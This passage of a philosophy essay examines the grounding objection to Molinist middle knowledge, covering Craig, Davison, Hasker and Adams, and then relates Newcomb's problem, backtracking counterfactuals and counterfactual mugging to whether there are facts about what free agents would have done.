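Craig develops Plantinga's response with the theory of truthmakers, the things in reality that make statements true. Truthmakers are not causes, though critics often ask who or what *causes* a counterfactual of freedom to be true. They don't have to be concrete objects either. "Dinosaurs are extinct today" is true, though there are no living dinosaurs to make it so. Many philosophers who believe in truthmakers also think that some truths lack them, and Craig has found no argument that counterfactuals of freedom must have them. If they do need truthmakers, he proposes facts that he calls "counterfacts". For example, what makes it true that he would buy a Mercedes if he were rich is the fact that he would buy one if he were rich.

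Davison accepts much of this but thinks the objection still stands. A critic need not say that every truth has a ground, only that a truth about a particular human being must have an explanation in that person's actual situation. The examples of dinosaurs and ravens do not contradict that rule. Counterfacts do not satisfy it, because a critic who asks why the statement is true will also ask why the counterfact holds. If the rule is right, the explanation must come from the merchant's actual situation, which includes his character and the absence of any miracles, and these support only "would probably".

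Craig also says that we often seem to know counterfactuals of freedom and that Scripture contains them, citing Paul's remark that the rulers of this age would not have crucified Jesus had they understood. Davison replies that we know only what people will probably do, and that the Bible never says explicitly that anyone is free in the libertarian sense. The same reply applies to Matthew 11:21.

Craig holds that asking for a further ground denies libertarian freedom, since nothing further makes a free person choose as he does. But when someone has actually chosen, the choice itself can at least serve as a ground. A libertarian can accept that actual free choices have no deeper explanation without accepting that there are facts about choices nobody made. Davison, who is inclined to Molinism, suggests that Molinists should admit that these facts have no explanation and argue that the theory's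 merits outweigh this drawback. This seems to be their most honest position, though it gives someone like Adams no reason to become a Molinist.

### The comparison with the future

Many Christians who doubt middle knowledge still believe that God knows what people will freely do tomorrow, even though those choices do not exist yet and nothing today makes them necessary. Richard Otte and other defenders of middle knowledge therefore argue that truths about what people will freely do and truths about what they would freely do must be accepted or rejected together. In their view, a counterfactual is true because of what *would* happen, just as a prediction is true because of what *will* happen.

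Hunt replies that a future choice will at some time be actual, whereas the merchant's repentance never will be. Otte thinks this difference is unimportant, because neither truths about future choices nor truths about what people would have done rest on anything past or present. Hunt answers with a parody of that argument. "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" does not rest on anything present or future, and neither do counterfactuals about what Caesar would have done otherwise, but nobody concludes that the crossing is as doubtful as the counterfactuals.

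He locates the deeper disagreement in the word "would". The merchant may be able to refuse even if he *will* repent, because "will" requires only that one of the possible futures turn out to be the real one. On Lewis's account, saying that he *would* repent means that he repents in all the relevantly similar worlds, so there is none in which he refuses. A Molinist can avoid this by following Stalnaker and assuming a single nearest world. Hunt notes that Stalnaker himself called this assumption "grossly implausible" as a claim about likeness between worlds, but kept it as an idealisation. The comparison with the future therefore works only for people who already read "would" as Molinists do.

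### Worlds as real places

Sijuwade (2022), in *Middle Knowledge and the Grounding Objection*, answers the critics by proposing concrete truthmakers for the counterfactuals. Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours and contain real people. If he was right, real choices in those worlds could ground the counterfactuals.

Sijuwade recognises that Lewis's version would create problems for a theist. It could imply a separate God for each world, and it makes the worlds exist independently of God and leaves God no choice about which is actual. In Sijuwade's revision, worlds are regions of space and time, and the same person, or the same God, can be present in several of them. All the worlds depend on God, who freely gives one of them the special status of being actual.

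Even if one accepts all this, it doesn't seem to help. The merchant repents in some of the real worlds where he sees the miracles and refuses in others, since both are possible. God can inspect all of these worlds and still not know what the merchant would have done. Hunt made much the same point in 1990 about a God who surveys every possible world from outside. Sijuwade says that God consults only the feasible worlds, but which worlds are feasible depends on the counterfactuals that the worlds were meant to ground.

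### Hasker's argument from the power to do otherwise

William Hasker attacked middle knowledge from another side in 1986 and again in his book *God, Time, and Knowledge* (1989). He asked who or what brings it about that a counterfactual of freedom is true, and argued that if the person it describes does not, that person is not free. His example is a student, Elizabeth, who accepts a research grant. Because the argument needs someone who is really in the situation, it applies more directly to Chorazin than to Tyre. Take a woman of Chorazin who saw the miracles and did not repent. Using the accounts in Merricks (2011), in *Truth and Molinism*, and in Craig, we can set it out as follows:

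1. Suppose it is true that if she saw the miracles, she would freely refuse to repent, and that she did see them and did freely refuse.
2. Her refusal brings about the truth of that counterfactual only if the counterfactual would have been false had she not refused.
3. It would still have been true. For a Molinist, counterfactuals of freedom are more fundamental than particular events, so the nearest worlds in which she does not refuse are ones where she never sees the miracles.
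4. So she does not bring about its truth by refusing. Since acting in the situation is the only way anyone could bring about the truth of such a counterfactual, she also cannot make it true that she would repent.
5. If she had repented on seeing the miracles, it would have followed that she would repent if she saw them.
6. If a person can bring something about, and something else that is not so would follow from it, she can bring that about too. Hasker calls this the power entailment principle.
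7. So she could not have repented on seeing the miracles, and her refusal was not free.

Hasker believes in free will, so he rejects the counterfactual about Tyre and Sidon. A Molinist who accepted Hasker's reasoning but kept the counterfactual would have to say that Jesus blamed the people of Chorazin for something they could not help.

Craig attacks step 3. Suppose he would answer his telephone if it rang, and it does ring. By Hasker's standard, a world where he lets it ring is further from ours than one where a flying pink elephant smashes through the window and destroys the telephone before he can answer. Craig sees no reason for a Molinist to agree. The counterfactuals may come before God's decree in the order of explanation, but that does not settle how much they count when we compare worlds.

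Merricks argues that Hasker's reasoning proves too much. On both Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories, a counterfactual is true whenever both its parts are true. So anyone who accepts either theory and believes the woman freely refused must accept both assumptions in step 1, whether or not they believe in middle knowledge. This is a serious difficulty for Hasker, who would have to reject a feature that both standard theories share.

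Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, is strongly inclined to think that something like Hasker's argument is sound, and looks for a version with fewer disputed steps. On the Molinist view, the truth about what the woman would do helps explain God's decision to create her, which helps explain her existence, which in turn helps explain her choices. So this truth comes before her choice in the order of explanation. But Adams says that if she refuses freely, nothing that rules out her repenting in that situation can come before her choice in this order. The truth about what she would do does rule it out, so she does not refuse freely.

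This version avoids Merricks's complaint, because only a Molinist puts the counterfactual before God's decision. Adams considers his principle about free action the most debatable part. A Molinist might instead say that a free choice must help explain whatever rules out the alternative, and accept circular explanation. Adams finds it implausible that her refusal could help explain a truth that comes before even God's decision to create her. A Molinist could also question the chain. The counterfactual gives God a reason, his decision brings her into existence, and her existence makes her choices possible. These are different relations, and it is less obvious than Adams thinks that together they make the counterfactual part of the explanation of her choice.

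Nevin Climenhaga and Daniel Rubio also argue from explanation in *Molinism: Explaining our Freedom Away* (2022). According to the abstract, reprinted in the post *Climenhaga & Rubio's Fantastic New Paper on Molinism* (2023) on the philosophy blog exapologist, they hold that if Molinism is true, some set of facts fully explains both Eve's sin and everything else she does that influences it. They conclude that agents like Eve would then not be free.

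Hasker revised his argument in *A new anti-Molinist argument* (1999). He argued that Molinists must say that people bring about the truth of the counterfactuals about them, and that this is impossible because those truths follow from events in the world's past. Merricks explains the idea as being that God has already acted on his middle knowledge, and nobody can now change what he knew when he acted. Cunningham (2016), in *Where Hasker's Anti-Molinist Argument Goes Wrong*, replies that the argument fails even if middle knowledge is part of the past, because treating it that way undermines Hasker's proof of the power entailment principle. Merricks suggests that Plantinga would go further and say that people have power over some facts about the past, including what God knew before they acted.

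## Newcomb's problem and the perfect predictor

The idea that people have some power over what God knew before they acted also comes up in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being who is extremely good at predicting people's choices offers you two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone, or both. The being has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that one, or left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. You know all this when you choose.

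| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### One box or two

People who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million, and people who take both boxes nearly always leave with $1,000. That looks like an excellent reason to take only the opaque box. But the million is either already there or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. Nozick asks you to imagine a friend who can see inside the opaque box and who, whatever he sees there, will hope you take both.

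Suppose the being is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. The expected value of taking one box is 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. If p is the being's accuracy, one box is worth $1,000,000p and both are worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p. One box is therefore worth more when p is above 0.5005, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Lewis (1979) gives the same threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and concludes that even a very poor predictor is enough to create the puzzle.

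This calculation belongs to evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what you should expect if you learn that you have done it. Causal decision theorists reject it because they judge an act by what it causes, and your choice can't cause the million to be in the box. Let q be your probability that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) sets out both calculations and defends the causal one for any version of the game that someone could run with present technology.

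Nozick used an example to show why evidence can mislead. A man knows that his father was one of two men, one of whom had a fatal hereditary disease that also makes people intellectually inclined. He slightly prefers graduate school to a career in baseball. Going to graduate school would be a sign that he has the disease, but Nozick thought it would be "perfectly wild" to play baseball for that reason, because the choice doesn't affect who his father was.

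One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so clever. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the predictor reserved the riches for irrational people, and that two-boxers had no million to take by the time they chose. He admits that one-boxers can consistently reject this reply, and he calls the debate a standoff. Some two-boxers disagree with each other about why taking both boxes is right. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, gives counterexamples to the principle behind the usual argument and defends that choice on other grounds.

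### God as the predictor

Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box. Benford, who worked with him, recalls in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) that Newcomb saw no point in fighting "a Godlike being". Nozick later approved of identifying the being with God, and some writers concluded that the player could not be free. Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes as a vote for free will, though this would almost certainly cost him the million.

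Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, thinks the player can be free, believe in God's foreknowledge and take the million. He uses an argument from Plantinga:

1. If you were to take both boxes, God would have believed that you would take both.
2. If you were to take both boxes and God had believed that you would, he would have put nothing in the opaque box.
3. So if you were to take both boxes, God would have put nothing in the opaque box.

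A parallel argument shows that if you were to take one box, the predictor would have put the million in it. The argument has the form A > B, (A and B) > C, therefore A > C. This form is valid on both Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories of counterfactuals. The second premise is a rule of the game, so a two-boxer has to reject the first.

The usual objection to the first premise is that it makes a choice cause a belief that God already had. Craig answers that the relation between a true statement and the event that makes it true is not causal. If you freely take one box on Friday, it was already true on Monday that you would, and God knew it on Monday because he knows every truth. Your choice makes God's belief true without causing anything in the past.

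### Counterfactuals that run backwards

Craig's first premise is a backtracking counterfactual, a claim about how the past would have been different if something later had been different. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (Gallow 2021) gives an example. You are standing on a high roof with no safety net below, and I say that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net and you would live. Neither of us seems to have said anything false. I assumed there would still be no net, whereas you assumed there would be one because you wouldn't jump otherwise.

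Lewis thinks the first way of reading counterfactuals is the standard one and the right one for Newcomb's problem. We keep the past as it was, including the contents of the boxes, and change only the choice. A player who is about to take both boxes can then truly say that he would be $1,000 poorer if he took only one. Terence Horgan thinks that keeping the being's accuracy matters more in this game. The nearest world in which a one-boxer takes both boxes is then one where the being foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. He argues that worlds in which the being makes a mistake are irrelevant to your decision, because you are almost certain, before thinking about what you will choose, that it has predicted correctly.

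Ellery Eells objected that this reasoning is circular. Horgan denied it, but later conceded that the dispute had reached a "hopeless stalemate", because a two-boxer can consistently refuse to justify his reading of counterfactuals by appeal to anything but counterfactuals. Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much. He argues that the two-boxer's refusal is shown to be unreasonable by Horgan's version of the game in which taking both boxes leads to the player's death. I doubt that this would persuade Lewis, who could say that whether the player dies was also settled before the choice.

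Craig also defends a different payoff table, with columns for "being predicts correctly" and "being predicts incorrectly". Neither choice is better in both columns, so the argument for taking both boxes seems to disappear. But if the million is already in the box, taking both boxes would make the prediction incorrect. Because the player's choice affects which column he is in, a causal decision theorist has no reason to treat the columns as fixed.

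Ordinary English won't settle the matter either. *Two-boxing is irrational* grants that we often use backtracking counterfactuals, as when someone who insists on eight hours' sleep says that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But it also grants that causal decision theorists can stipulate which kind of conditional their theory uses.

Craig's argument is stronger when the predictor is a God who cannot make mistakes. There is then no possible world in which you take both boxes and find the million, so even Lewis's standard reading supports taking one box. Nozick had said that if the predictor sees the future, "You take only what is in the second box." Craig concludes that God's foreknowledge of your choice shows that you will not choose otherwise, but not that you cannot.

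### Fischer's reply

John Martin Fischer thinks this last step is a mistake. Fischer (1992), in *Critical Notice*, reviews a later book in which Craig repeats his treatment of Newcomb's problem. He separates two claims, which in the case of the boxes are:

- You can take both boxes.
- If you took both boxes, God would have believed something different in the past.

The second claim may be true without the first. Suppose Fischer is chained to his desk and cannot break the chains. It may well be true that if he left his office, he would not have been chained, but it does not follow that he can leave or that he has any power over the chains. Fischer argues that if we can't change the past, God's past belief may be an obstacle of the same kind. He also thinks that casting God as the predictor of a free choice begs the question, because the dispute is about whether God can foreknow one.

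Fischer is right that the backtracking counterfactual is not enough. But his chains are not quite like God's belief, because they explain why he stays in the office, whereas on Craig's account the choice explains the belief. Swenson (2017), in *Fischer on Foreknowledge and Explanatory Dependence*, argues that if God's beliefs depend on the future in this way, we have good reason to deny that the past is fixed. Merricks had argued similarly, and Todd and Fischer (2013), in *The Truth about Foreknowledge*, found the denial implausible. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, disputes Fischer's further claim that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still take both boxes.

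Molinists have a further difficulty with Craig's answer. They think God knows that you will take one box because he knows that you *would* take it if he offered you the game, and he has decided to offer it. Since they place the fact about what you would do before even God's decision to create you, they cannot easily say that his belief rests on the choice itself. In this paper Craig writes only about foreknowledge and does not mention middle knowledge. Pendergraft's chapter comparing Newcomb's predictor with the God of traditional Christianity is also about whether foreknowledge rules out freedom.

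### What a prediction can rest on

A predictor might know what to put in the box in any of these ways:

- By foresight, it sees the choice you actually make.
- By middle knowledge, it knows what you would freely do if you faced the choice.
- By inference, it works out your choice from your character, your brain or some other fact about how you are.

All three could lead to the same contents in the box if someone actually plays the game, but they give different results for a choice nobody ever makes.

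Foresight is enough to predict which boxes a player will actually take, but Molina argued that it is not enough to know what Tyre would have done, since Tyre never saw the miracles. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) makes a related point about probabilities. The probability of finding the million if you take both boxes is the probability that you take both and find it, divided by the probability that you take both. If the predictor is certain that you will take only one, the second probability is zero and the division is undefined. So perfect knowledge of the actual choice does not give the predictor even a probability for what would have followed from the other one.

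Fischer notes in *More on Molinism* that a God with only foresight must take people's future free acts as given, whereas a God with middle knowledge can use that knowledge to decide which world to make actual. If God hosted Newcomb's game, foresight would let him fill the boxes correctly for everyone who plays. It wouldn't help him decide whom to invite, since people he leaves out make no choice for him to see. With middle knowledge, he could choose to invite only people who would take one box. Deciding whether to do miracles in Tyre is like deciding whom to invite.

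It is much less clear how God would come by middle knowledge. Early Molinists appealed to "supercomprehension", God's more than perfect grasp of free agents, but Mooney knows of no one who accepts this today. Flint calls it "a rather murky and unhelpful concept", and Freddoso thinks it may be the weakest part of the theory.

We can describe ways a predictor could infer a player's choice. Neal discusses a game-show story in which an oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, then leaves her opaque box empty because such students usually take both boxes. Neal points out that the contestant could work this out before choosing, which spoils the puzzle. A subtler use of categories could still beat chance, but he argues that a predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts to be almost perfectly accurate. If such a simulation would be conscious, a player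 could not tell whether he was the real person or the simulation. Since he might be the simulation, his choice might cause the million to be there, so he should take one box even under causal decision theory.

Lewis had already described simulation as the best kind of predictive process. The predictor makes a replica of a person, puts it in a replica of his situation and sees what it does. Unlike foresight, this method also works for situations that never arise. Someone with a replica of a Tyrian merchant could show it the miracles and see whether it repented.

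### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the player always goes on to make the choice that the being predicted. A closer parallel to Tyre appeared in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a perfectly honest being called Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. The game will never be repeated.

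Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses you $100. According to LessWrong, people who discuss the problem generally agree that you should commit yourself in advance if you can, but they disagree about what to do if you did not. Both causal and evidential decision theory imply that you should refuse, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Under updateless decision theory, you follow the policy that looked best before you learned how the coin landed, so you pay.

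The story resembles Tyre when the coin lands heads, because Omega then pays you or doesn't according to a choice it never asks you to make. Nesov does not draw the comparison with Tyre or Molina. A commenter on his post invented a case closer to the dispute in Augustine, in which a second being, No-mega, asks you nothing and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused Omega. Augustine's opponents similarly supposed that God judged dead infants by how they would have responded to the gospel.

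Nesov says that Omega can "compute the counterfactual truth". If you are deterministic, like a computer program that always gives the same output for the same input, Omega can do this by running a copy of you, telling it that the coin landed tails and seeing whether it pays. If it does, the claim that you would have paid is grounded in how you work and the laws that govern you. But these settle your choice in advance, so you are not free in the libertarian sense.

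If you have libertarian freedom, a perfect replica of you might pay when you would not. If Omega made 1,000 replicas and 900 of them paid, that would be good evidence that you would *probably* have paid, which is as much as Adams allows. Omega still could not tell from this which group you would have been in.

Omega may not need to know that. Suppose it makes its prediction before the toss and is right with probability r about the people it goes on to ask, whether they pay or refuse. Suppose also that its predictions are just as good a guide to people who get heads. Then a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × r × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 0.5 × (1 − r) × $10,000. Paying is the better policy whenever r is above 0.505. We can check Omega's record only on tails, since nobody on heads has to choose. Probabilities drawn from that record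 are enough to create the puzzle, but Molina's God has to be certain about each person.

We could instead stipulate that Omega is never wrong about what free people would have done. The story then contains true counterfactuals of freedom only because we put them there, and a critic who doubts that there are any will doubt that such a being is possible. So these puzzles do not by themselves answer the grounding objection. Nesov's story is easy to follow, but that is not much evidence that there are facts about what libertarian agents would have done, because the story works equally well for deterministic people and for people who would only probably have paid. This weakens an argument a Molinist might make, that nobody who hears the story asks what makes it true that they would have paid, which suggests that such claims make sense without a further ground.
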